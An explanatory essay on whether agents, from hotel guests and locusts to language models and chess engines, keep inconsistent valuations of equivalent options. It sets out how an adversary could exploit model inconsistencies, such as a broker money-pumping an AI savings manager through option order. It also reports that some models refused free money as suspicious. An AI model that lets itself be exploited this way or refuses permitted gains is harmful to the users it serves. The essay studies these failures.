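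A rival called Transparent charges $100 for a room, gives the extras away, and warns the public about Hilton's charges. Guests who hear the warning realise that they can book at Hilton and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a cell phone and taking taxis. If this inconvenience is equivalent to a $10 charge, a stay at Hilton costs them the equivalent of $90 in all. So Transparent's campaign makes Hilton's guests better off and hurts Hilton, but doesn't bring Transparent any customers.

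The outcome depends on how many guests are unaware of the extras. If 75% are unaware, Hilton earns an average of $15 per guest from extras and charges $85 for the room. Informed guests then bear a cost of $95, still less than Transparent's $100. If only 25% are unaware, the room costs $95 and informed guests would bear a cost of $105, so they would rather stay at Transparent. Gabaix and Laibson show that firms can keep hiding the price of extras when

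share of unaware customers > cost of avoiding the extras / highest price firms can charge for them.

In the hotel example this is 10/20, or half. When most guests are unaware, competition is more likely to remove the honest hotel than the guests who make mistakes.

For a guest who will use the extras anyway, an $80 room with $20 of extras is the same outcome as a $100 room with free extras. An unaware guest prefers the first. Like the history student, this guest doesn't know the two are equivalent, though the missing information is usually in the small print.

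Laibson describes two online auction experiments that show a similar effect. Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay with different shipping charges. Sales with free shipping brought in $7.54, while those with $3.99 shipping brought in $10.14, including the shipping charge. Buyers who counted the whole price would have lowered their bids by the cost of shipping and paid the same total. Later, Brown, Hossain and Morgan ran 76 auctions for iPods and estimated that adding $1 to a shipping charge shown only at checkout raised revenue by $1.13. When they showed the charge at the top of the page, the increase was still 66 cents. Disclosure removed less than half of the effect, which suggests that many buyers had the information and didn't use it.

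Even so, unaware customers may lose little overall. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, show that in a simple competitive market where everyone ignores the hidden charge, firms return all the proceeds through lower advertised prices. The guests who pay $80 and then $20 have paid exactly what the room cost. Heidhues and Kőszegi then explain why this often fails in practice:

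- Informed customers take some of the money. When 75% of guests are unaware, those guests pay $105, and their extra $5 helps to pay for everyone else's cheap rooms.
- Firms may be unable to cut the advertised price far enough. If a bank paid people to open accounts, it might attract many who took the money and never used the account. Very low prices can also make customers suspicious.
- People may buy things that aren't worth the full price. A guest who values a room at $90 will book it at $80 and end up paying $100.

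These losses do little to remove the customers who suffer them. Most people live on wages, and a hotel guest who overpays by $5 will still have a salary next month. Gabaix and Laibson expect that even if customers learn to avoid the charge, new customers will arrive, some old ones will forget, and firms will invent new charges.

### Why small mistakes cost so little

An agent may also survive because its mistakes are small. Akerlof and Yellen (1985), in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?*, point out that someone who slightly misses the best choice loses much less than one might expect. Suppose x* is the best choice, and the value of choosing x is

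U(x) = U(x*) − (k/2)(x − x*)²,

where k is a positive constant. Missing the best choice by d costs kd²/2, so halving the mistake cuts the loss to a quarter. Most smooth curves look roughly like this near their highest point, because the slope there is zero.

Ben's bets on rain follow this pattern. When he overestimated the chance of rain by 5 percentage points, he lost 1% of his relative wealth over one wet day and one dry day. If he overestimated it by 1 point, he would lose only 0.04%, because the two days would multiply his relative wealth by 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996. A mistake a fifth as large would make him lose wealth 25 times more slowly.

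We can apply the same reasoning to a valuation gap. Suppose a contract is worth 50 to an agent, but its name makes the agent willing to pay 50 + d. Honest sellers offer it at prices spread evenly between 40 and 60. The agent makes a mistake only when the price falls between 50 and 50 + d, which happens with probability d/20, and it then overpays by d/2 on average. Its expected loss per offer is

(d/20) × (d/2) = d²/40.

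If the agent also values the same contract at 50 − d under another name, an adversary can gain the full difference, 2d, on every pair of trades.

| | d = 5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per honest offer | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| Loss per pair of trades with an adversary | 10 | 2 |

When the gap shrinks to a fifth, the adversary's profit does too, but the loss in honest trade shrinks to a twenty-fifth. Ordinary competition therefore creates hardly any pressure to close a small gap. An adversary creates much more, especially if it can raise the stakes, as long as it thinks the gap is worth looking for.

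### Locusts that prefer the food they met when hungry

Natural selection has had far longer than any market to remove inconsistent agents, yet some animals value equally good foods differently. In *State-Dependent Learned Valuation Drives Choice in an Invertebrate*, Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer (2006) studied desert locusts that had learned about two equally good food sources, one while hungry and the other while better fed. When the locusts could choose, they preferred the source they had learned about while hungry.

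Researchers had found similar preferences in humans and other vertebrates. Because locusts are only distantly related to vertebrates, Pompilio and colleagues suggest that the preference is probably a good solution to problems that many animals face. The experiment measured what locusts choose but not how their choices affect survival in the wild, so we can only suggest why natural selection might leave the preference in place.

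Food benefits a hungry animal more than a full one. An animal that remembers how much it benefited from each source can use those memories to return to useful ones. The memories are misleading only when the animal compares a source it found when hungry with one it found when full. An animal that usually finds one source at a time may rarely have to make that comparison.

When it does, the mistake may do no harm. If the two foods are equally good, as they were in the experiment, the locust does equally well whichever it chooses, so e = 0 in the wealth model. The preference does harm only if it leads the locust to choose a worse food, and if the foods are nearly equal, the harm is small. It is also not obvious who could play the part of the book dealer, selling the locust its favourite food and buying it back as the other one.

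Correcting the preference might have its own disadvantage. The locust would need to remember how hungry it was at each meal and adjust its memory of the food accordingly. If the extra effort reduced its number of surviving offspring by 0.1%, and better choices increased the number by only 0.01%, selection would favour the inconsistent locust.

Very small disadvantages can also persist by chance. In a population of 1,000 breeding animals, a trait that reduces the number of surviving offspring by 0.01% is almost as likely to spread as one that makes no difference, because random variation in which animals survive and breed has a much larger effect.

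## Do capable AI systems treat equivalent inputs alike?

Researchers can offer an AI system the same choice in different forms thousands of times, more often than biologists can test a locust. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with twelve language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had to answer with a single token, the letter of the portfolio it chose.

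Some menus offered a portfolio against itself, so options A and B had the same return and the same risk. A model that treats equivalent options alike should be equally likely to give either letter. Buchanan and Foster score this as

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

where P(A) is the probability that the model answers A. The score is 1 if the letters are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same one.

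They also tested whether each model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk than the alternative, and whether its odds of choosing one portfolio over another stayed the same when they added a third that was worse than both. A perfect score is again 1.

| Model | Favours the better portfolio | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
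| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

All twelve models scored 1.000 at favouring the better portfolio, but nine of them scored below 0.1 on identical portfolios.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this second result has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio whichever letter the model gives. To profit, a trader would have to attach a fee to one of the options, which would make it worse than the other. Seven of the models saw menus with one worse option in both orders, and they chose the better portfolio, whatever its position, in all 1,260 comparisons. But the portfolios on those menus differed by whole percentage points, so we can't tell whether a model would notice a fee of a hundredth of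 a point.

### When the order decides

Order matters more when neither option is clearly better. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the same seven models chose the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This happened on 14% of menus that offered more return for more risk, and on 42% of menus where the two portfolios should have been about equally attractive to the model.

Choosing a portfolio by its position in a list doesn't harm an investor who is indifferent between the options, but it could help a broker run a money pump. Suppose a model manages someone's savings and prefers whichever of two similar portfolios, X and Y, is listed first. If the savings are in X, the broker can list Y first and charge a small fee to swap, then list X first and charge another fee to swap back.

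We can estimate how large the fees could be. Buchanan and Foster report how much a model's internal scores change, on average, with an option's position and with each percentage point of risk-adjusted return. Dividing the first effect by the second, we find that a favourable position is worth about 0.4 percentage points of return to Gemma 4, 2.2 to Qwen 3 (14B) and 4.5 to Llama 3.1 (8B). So Llama, which came closest to treating identical portfolios alike, would accept the highest fees. It would also turn down many of the broker's offers, because it responds so weakly to returns that its choices are close to random.

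The broker would have to find out which position a model favours, which isn't always simple. Qwen 3 (8B), for example, favoured the first option on average across one set of menus and the second across another. The experiment also doesn't show that the scheme works, since the models only chose from menus and never owned a portfolio or paid a fee.

The third option could also be useful to a seller. If adding a worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three, the score would be 0.503, like Claude 4.6 Sonnet's. A model that had chosen A over B 90% of the time might then choose it 75% of the time. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, enough to take A from 90% to 37%. This isn't strictly a framing effect, because it changes the available options rather than their descriptions, but a seller can often add an unattractive option for free.

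Rewording the options is a more direct test of description invariance. Buchanan and Foster presented the same figures in full sentences and in a compact layout, and estimated each model's attitude to risk under both. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Their estimates imply that Ministral 3 (8B) would choose the riskier portfolio 42% of the time when reading sentences and 59% of the time when reading the compact version, after correcting for position. If the model always gave its most likely answer, the wording alone would reverse its choice, which could matter to an investor because the portfolios differ in risk and return.

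These are the preferences a model has before it reasons, and they concern only portfolios. Buchanan and Foster chose models that don't deliberate by default, and they leave open whether the same preferences govern longer chains of reasoning.

### Two names for the same money

If inconsistencies survive because they cost nothing, they should shrink as they cost more. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this on two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The models were told about a country with two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one, but where people prefer one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Because the currencies are equal in value, the lottery always pays 10 units.

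When the sure amount was also 10, models lost nothing by following people's taste in currencies, and did so in 37.5% of sessions. When the sure amount was only 5, they still did so in 17.0% of sessions, giving up half the money to get the popular currency.

Resale value can't justify giving up 50% to get Tenits. If people would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas, someone who holds Tenits might be able to sell them at a premium, but the largest premium this example supports is about 9%. Yechiam and Tarabeih also ran a version in which people preferred 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o interpreted the people's choices in this version as evidence that they liked Tenits better.

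GPT-4o took part in both experiments. It reliably favoured the better portfolio when it was obvious from the numbers which was better. To see that 5 Tenits are worse than the lottery, it had to use the exchange rate to treat two names as one kind of money, and it sometimes failed to do this. Yechiam and Tarabeih found no significant difference in how closely the two models followed people's preferences. The stakes were hypothetical, so neither model lost anything.

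### The price of an hour in four languages

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to act as a personal assistant whose user had just arrived at an appointment. The user could have a refund in return for waiting, and the model had to accept or decline. By varying the refund between 10 cents and €1,000, Cedro and colleagues estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time. These are some of their estimates for a 60-minute wait:

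| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |

A model might use the language of a request to guess where the user lives and what an hour is worth there. Cedro and colleagues considered this and found that the differences between languages don't clearly follow the cost of living. There is also no obvious reason why €1,000 would be too little for a Chinese speaker to spend an hour in a waiting room with snacks.

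These inconsistencies can affect the user even without an adversary. If a clinic offers €3 for the delay, Llama will usually accept in English and decline in French, although the room and the refund are the same. A clinic that knew this could write to Llama in English and buy its patients' time cheaply. To run a money pump, it would also have to sell the hour back at the French price. Cedro and colleagues didn't test whether the models would pay to avoid a wait, so their results show only that a one-sided bargain is possible, like the one Bayer gets from its customers.

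Language had the largest effect, but other changes also mattered. Writing the request in the first person lowered GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised DeepSeek V3's from €1.82 to €4.41. While debugging their code, Cedro and colleagues also found an offer that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted or rejected depending on a single space in the prompt, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

### Two ways to ask for a price

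Newer models also give inconsistent answers when researchers ask about the same preference in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave each model a description of a user's tastes, then asked for the most the user would pay for each item. They also showed the model two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

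A model's estimates of the most a guest would pay for each of two rooms should determine its estimate of the price difference at which the guest would switch between them. Suppose a model estimates that a guest would pay at most $300 for room X and $250 for room Y. If both rooms have the same listed price, the guest should need a $50 discount to accept Y instead of X. If the model instead estimates that the guest would pay $20 extra for Y, its answers conflict. A dealer who could trade at all these prices would sell the guest X for $300, charge $20 to swap it for Y, and buy Y back for $250, leaving the guest with no room and $70 less.

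Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of them. The set of values that best fitted a model's answers still differed from them by an average of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

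A direct comparison of two offers should also equal the sum of a series of smaller comparisons leading from one to the other, but it differed by more than chance in 6% to 69% of cases. In a small additional test, every model had larger errors when Ford and colleagues divided the comparison into 8 or 16 steps rather than two, so an adversary could choose the number of steps that suited it.

Like the preference reversals in people, these are failures of procedure invariance. Nobody exploited them in this study. But software that used such answers to choose a hotel for a user would sometimes pick a different one depending on which question its designers had used, and a user with settled tastes would be worse off with one of the two hotels.

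It isn't clear that stronger models did better. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had smaller errors on hotels than the three open models, whose developers publish their internals. But on flights, the open model GPT-OSS 120B had a smaller error than Claude or GPT-5.5, and Claude had the most reversals. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest error on hotels but the fewest disagreements beyond chance, perhaps because its answers varied so much that chance was harder to rule out. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't say whether people would have been more consistent.

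### Inconsistency measured in money

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to predict sporting records in successive years. Some of the predicted records got worse over time, which a record can't do. We can therefore know that at least one forecast in such a series is wrong before we see the actual results.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores this sort of mistake by the guaranteed profit a trader could make betting against the forecasts. The paper treats the forecasts as the prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer that raises its price as people buy and lowers it as they sell.

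Suppose a forecaster gives both the challenger and the incumbent, the only candidates in an election, a 55% chance of winning. The dealer starts by paying 55 cents for a contract on either candidate that is worth $1 if that candidate wins, and the price falls as a trader sells more. In a market of the size used for the score, both prices reach 50 cents after the trader has sold about a fifth of a contract on each candidate, and selling more would gain nothing. The average price is about 52.5 cents, so the trader makes about 5 cents a pair on a fifth of a pair, or about 1 cent. If the price had stayed at 55 cents, the trader would have made 10 cents on every pair, as with the election agent.

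In general, if the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit works out at

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √(q(1 − p))).

The trader's profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. A check counts as failed when the profit is at least 1 cent, so the forecaster in the example only just fails. If it gave each candidate 52.5%, halving the excess, the profit would be a quarter of a cent and it would pass. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives an event 5% and its negation 99%, the excess is 4 points, compared with 10 in the election example, but the trader could make 1.6 cents.

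The profit from trading against a dealer whose prices move shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, rather than in proportion to it as with the election agent, so small inconsistencies attract much less attention. But the trader in the score is imaginary, so a forecaster that fails the check loses nothing unless someone actually bets against it.

### Does more computation remove the gaps?

Asking a model to reason before it answers reduces some inconsistencies and makes others worse. In the study of waiting times, every model turned down or undervalued free money in at least one scenario. Some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and when Cedro and colleagues asked why, the models often said the offer was suspicious. Several also tended to reject refunds of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting similar amounts. When the models reasoned first, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 stopped refusing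 free money, others refused it less often, and the odd reaction to round numbers mostly disappeared.

Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning had the opposite effect on position bias. They asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the average effect of position grew in all four, reversing direction in one. For Llama 3.1 (8B), a favourable position was worth about 4.5 points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a model's reasoning may rationalise the bias, which would fit both results. It is hard to argue well for refusing free money, but when two portfolios are nearly equal, a model can find a reason to choose the one it already favours.

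Training can remove the bias directly. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen attitude to risk, while penalising them for favouring a letter when the portfolios were identical or for changing their preference when the portfolios swapped places. Both versions scored about 0.99 on identical portfolios, up from 0.836. An earlier training method without those penalties scored 0.997 for one attitude to risk but only 0.606 for the other, so learning a consistent preference didn't reliably lead to equal treatment. The training didn't involve exploiting the model. It is an example of Grace's second route, in which an agent's designer makes it more consistent. Buchanan and Foster tested the result only on portfolios.

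Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays at a superhuman level, sometimes rates equivalent positions differently. Its ratings run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither king can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's ratings. This difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and 0.75 in 0.02%, or about 40 positions.

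Leela was much more consistent on 400,000 positions from a database of games. When Fluri and colleagues swapped White's and Black's roles, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so Leela's inconsistency may be concentrated where it has mattered least. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because Leela had seven chances to be inconsistent on each pawnless position and only one on each of the others.

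Leela rates a position by looking ahead through possible moves. Letting it examine eight times as many moves reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues plotted failures against search on logarithmic scales and found a nearly straight line. If that line continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

An adversary can also look for positions that a system evaluates inconsistently. Fluri and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies and keeps the altered positions that produce the largest ones in turn. Against a version of Leela with four times the usual amount of search, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

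Some inconsistencies were signs of mistakes that could lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chances at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. An opponent could exploit a blunder like that without knowing about the inconsistency. But to exploit a badly misjudged rotation, the opponent would have to steer the game into a kind of position that turned up about once in 5,000 random tries, and would probably lose to Leela before reaching it.

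## Which inconsistencies could a very capable agent keep?

Leela can't inspect its own ratings and repair them. A more capable agent might, and a much-discussed argument that it would comes from Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety. The conclusion of Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* is that people won't be able to name in advance any inconsistency that a highly optimised agent will show. The argument covers every way of breaking the laws of probability or expected utility theory, so it applies to valuation gaps too. It has three premises:

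1. Inconsistent agents sometimes act in ways that leave them plainly worse off.
2. Strong, general optimisation removes plainly wasteful behaviour when a cheap alternative exists.
3. If people can predict an inconsistency, and it is large enough for them to care about, the agent can find it and will gain by removing it.

### Losses that anyone can see

Arbital's first example is a money pump, in which someone spends $150 on taxi rides in a circle because they always prefer the next city. A second example is closer to a framing effect. A switch determines which of two gambles a player gets, and two ten-sided dice then produce a number from 00 to 99.

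| Switch | 00–89 | 90 | 91–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Most people prefer B, so the player pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. The first die then shows that the number will be in the nineties. Now A offers a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer A. The player pays another cent to move the switch back.

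Before the first roll, "a 10% chance of $1 million" and "a 10% chance of reaching a certain $1 million" describe the same gamble. A player who had thought of A in the second way might have left the switch alone and kept both cents.

The second premise requires only that the agent, its programmers or a training process respond to the waste. Nobody needs to know a theorem or think of the behaviour as irrational. Arbital accepts that a process could overlook some kind of inconsistency and still produce a very capable agent. But the inconsistency would last only if the agent overlooked it too, since otherwise the agent would later remove it.

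*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), also by Grace, is more cautious. In its account, an agent corrects an inconsistency only if it notices it, cares about it, is able to change, and also faces a realistic chance of loss large enough to make the problem a priority.

An agent might also lose money and see no reason to change. The election agent liked both of the trades that lost it 10, so it might conclude that losing 10 this way is good. Arbital rules this out by assuming that the agent consistently prefers having more money, or more of something money can buy, which is reasonable for most agents that trade. It is harder to say in general whether the likely loss is large enough to make an agent change, and AI Impacts concludes that the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

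### What people can predict

Arbital accepts that perfect consistency would take too much computation for any real agent. Suppose a mathematical claim A is a theorem, and claim B is a useful step in proving it. An agent might give A a low probability when asked about A alone, but give "A and B" a higher one because hearing about B helps it see how to prove A. "A and B" can't be more likely than A, so anyone who compares the two answers can see a mistake.

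The third premise therefore concerns only what people can predict. If they can work out that an agent will be inconsistent, an agent with more computing power can work it out too. An inconsistency significant enough for people to notice should also do enough damage to be worth removing.

But people may find an inconsistency because they can see more of the agent's answers, not because they can do more computing. Suppose an assistant puts a value on a user's time in thousands of separate conversations and remembers none of them. A researcher can send it the same request in English and in French and compare the two values. The assistant might be much cleverer than the researcher but never see the two answers together. AI Impacts makes a similar point, that an agent may not have easy access to all its preferences. This objection is weaker if the assistant can run the same test on copies of itself,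 or if its designers run it.

People also notice inconsistencies that do no damage, such as a language model's habit of choosing the first of two identical portfolios.

Even if the third premise is true, it concerns how the agent appears to people. If an agent looks perfectly consistent to us, an adversary with more computing power could still find equivalent outcomes that the agent values differently.

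### The exception that Arbital allows

Arbital makes an exception for predictable inconsistencies that are "not at all damaging to the agent", and so not worth even a tiny amount of computing power to remove. The exception applies only if nobody could use the inconsistency to bring about an outcome the agent likes less than the best one available, or to make it spend resources it would otherwise have kept. It covers inconsistent choices between identical portfolios, but not the election agent if an adversary could trade with it, even if none ever does.

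But Arbital's second premise is that optimisation will remove wasteful behaviour if this takes a reasonable amount of computation, so an agent might also keep an inconsistency that does some damage if repairing it would take more computation than the repair is worth. AI Impacts likewise reconstructs the argument as predicting that advanced AI will be "fairly coherent, at least to a level of approximation".

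The Arbital page *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) describes a way that a powerful agent might not be highly optimised. Someone could run known algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power, then prevent the resulting agent from changing itself or creating other agents. Such an agent might keep even inconsistencies that harm it. According to the page, this would be unusual in two ways, because the agent would have to become powerful without strong, general optimisation and then not optimise itself. The second condition seems harder to arrange, since someone would have to control what a powerful agent does.

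Leela partly fits this description, because training optimised its play but it doesn't revise its own program. Arbital also warns against relying on the prediction that an agent will be consistent, without other safeguards, when designing safe AI.

### What a gap costs in a year

Whether an agent should repair a valuation gap depends on how much it expects to lose. Here is an illustrative calculation, with invented numbers:

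expected yearly loss = occasions × chance of notice × (gap − trading costs).

An occasion is a time when the agent trades under both descriptions, and the chance of notice is the chance that an adversary spots the pair on that occasion. Suppose this chance is 1%, a pair of trades costs the agent 2, and it can pay 5 to remove the inconsistency permanently.

| Occasions per year | Gap | Expected yearly loss | Time for the repair to pay for itself |
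|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 80 | 23 days |
| 1 | 10 | 0.08 | 62.5 years |
| Any number | Below 2 | 0 | Never |

The adversary doesn't trade if the gap is below 2, because it would lose money. The formula counts only what the adversary keeps. Counting the agent's full loss of 10 on each pair would raise the first two figures to 100 and 0.10 without changing the comparison.

The formula also treats every occasion separately, as if adversaries forgot what they had noticed. Suppose instead that the first adversary to notice the pair exploits it on every later occasion, and the agent doesn't react. An agent with 1,000 occasions would then expect to lose on about 900 of them, or about 7,200 in total, while an agent with one occasion would still expect to lose only 0.08 in the first year. The difference could be even greater, because adversaries have more reason to look for a pair that the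 agent trades often.

On these figures, even a very capable agent would probably leave rarely traded gaps alone. But it might be able to close many of them at once. Suppose it has 10,000 gaps that each lose 0.08 a year, for a total of 800 a year. Closing them separately would cost 50,000. Converting every contract to a standard form before pricing it, as Tversky and Kahneman suggest, might close them all for 2,000, which the agent would recover in two and a half years. It would also close any gaps that cost nothing but have the same cause. This seems to me a better argument for consistency than the idea that agents will find and fix each harmless gap, though it only works if one method can handle many kinds of description.

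Repairs may also get cheaper. If the cost of 5 is mostly computing, and computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the repair would cost 0.05 and be worth making even for a gap that loses 0.08 a year. A gap that loses nothing would still not be worth repairing on its own.

### Whose loss counts?

An inconsistency may be harmless to an agent but not to the person it works for. Grace gives the example of an AI system that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. If it cares about the day, it has no internal conflict and no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the system.

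She also describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, or $52 more a year, for no more than the original membership offered. The salesperson only had to keep making offers, without searching for a hidden equivalence.

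A company that runs an agent for many people may notice a loss that no single customer would notice. If 10,000 customers each trade a pair once a year, each expects to lose 0.08, and few would spend 5 to prevent it. Together they expect to lose 800 a year, so the company could save them far more than 5 by repairing the agent once.

### How long can a harmless gap last?

An agent might keep a gap for any of these reasons:

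| Why the gap survives | Example | What could make it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Either choice gives the same result | A model always picks the first of two identical portfolios | Someone adds a fee to the first, too small for the model to notice |
| Nobody trades the outcome | An agent values a museum's painting more as "Whistler's Mother" than as "Arrangement in Grey and Black No. 1" | The museum starts renting out the painting |
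| Nobody can find the equivalence | Two contracts on sixty events always pay the same, but checking every outcome takes thirty-six years | A computer a thousand times faster does it in thirteen days |
| The gap is smaller than the trading costs | An agent's two prices for a contract differ by 1, and a pair of trades costs 2 | The contract becomes a hundred times larger, the gap grows to 100, and the trades still cost 2 |
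| A price margin covers the gap | The election agent buys 5 below its valuations and sells 5 above them | Competition forces it to cut its margin to 1, so an adversary can make 8 on each pair before costs |

Most of these gaps are harmless only because of the market or the technology around the agent. They can last only until someone finds a way to profit from them, and adversaries have a reason to look for one.

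In prediction markets, for example, an agent that quoted different prices for the same event on two platforms might suddenly attract many adversaries if the platforms adopted the shared way of identifying events that Gebele and Matthes found missing. The language model that Saguillo and colleagues used to find related markets sometimes got stuck in reasoning loops, and they wanted future models to handle larger sets of markets at once. The most successful trader in their data made about $2 million from arbitrage, so traders would be willing to pay for better search tools.

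A far-sighted agent could repair a gap before it becomes costly. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that a new market next year will cost it 80, its expected loss is 8, so paying 5 now to repair the gap is better than doing nothing. Waiting may be better still if the agent can spot the new market and repair the gap before anyone exploits it, because it then pays the 5 only if the market appears. A capable agent might therefore knowingly keep thousands of gaps and watch each for the first sign of trade, as long as watching takes few resources.

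The tie between identical portfolios is the most durable case. New markets and faster computers don't make it costly to choose between two things that are exactly the same. An agent that picks the better option, or the first one when they are equal, could do so forever without losing anything.

Some inconsistencies may even be useful. Grace suggests that hypocrisy can benefit social animals, so evolution may have favoured some apparent incoherence in humans. She also warns against reading too much into humans still being inconsistent, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The pressure on an agent to become consistent depends partly on how easily it can change itself.

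### Merging descriptions without an adversary

An inconsistency can make an agent waste effort even if nobody exploits it. Grace compares this to a company that rotates between three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. An agent that values a project differently under two descriptions might start it under one and cancel it under the other. It would then have a reason to value the project the same under both, so that it could finish its work.

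Merging descriptions can also save memory and planning effort. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, often describe the world as a set of states. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the definition of bisimulation, a classic rule for merging states without losing anything that matters to the agent's rewards. Two states s and s′ can belong to the same group only if, for every action a,

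r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

and the chance of moving into each group of merged states is the same from both. The first condition says that the immediate reward is the same, and the second that the future is the same once we ignore differences within groups.

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates this with a room containing dishes. An agent could ignore the wallpaper and merge all views in which the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty. With 1,000 arrangements of dishes and 20 wallpapers, it would need to remember 1,000 states instead of 20,000. If it stores one value for each merged state, it can't value the same arrangement differently because of the wallpaper. It then satisfies description invariance in that room without meeting an adversary.

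Merging states can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs to explore. According to *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (2019), if the agent already knows a good way to merge states, the amount it needs depends on the number of merged states instead of the original number.

The rule also separates descriptions that carry different information. If a seller tends to say "lean" when the beef is better than usual, the two labels predict different outcomes, so the agent shouldn't treat them as equivalent.

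### The cost of knowing what to merge

These savings depend on knowing which states to merge, and finding out can take a lot of computation or experience. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that finding the way of merging states that compresses them most is NP-hard. Choosing from a list can be difficult too. The 2019 study of sample complexity shows that if an agent has N candidate ways to merge states, and one of them is a bisimulation, no algorithm can always exploit this with an amount of experience that grows more slowly than N and stays manageable in other respects. An agent with a million candidates might therefore need more experience to choose one than it would save by using it.

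*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the related problem of when a system can ignore one of its inputs without changing its decisions. It can do so only if the cases it can no longer tell apart call for the same response. One of Simas's examples is a delivery form that records an address and whether the customer must sign. Without the signature field, two orders to the same address look identical, even if the courier should hand over one parcel and may leave the other at the door.

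To discard an input safely, a system has to establish that no possible case depends on it, while keeping the input requires no such check. Simas shows that if a compact circuit computes the value of each action, checking whether one input can be discarded is coNP-complete, even with only two actions. A full table of values would make the check simpler, but with n yes-or-no inputs it would have 2ⁿ rows.

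Testing on familiar cases can be misleading. Simas examined a program that recognises handwritten digits from sixteen image blocks, each of which can take four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's decisions on 510 distinct test inputs, but reproducing its decisions on every possible combination of values took fifteen. Someone who relied on the tests would have discarded four blocks that sometimes matter. Simas could check all 4.3 billion combinations without listing them because the program was a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into regions that each have one answer. An agent with a similarly clear structure could check its own descriptions more easily.

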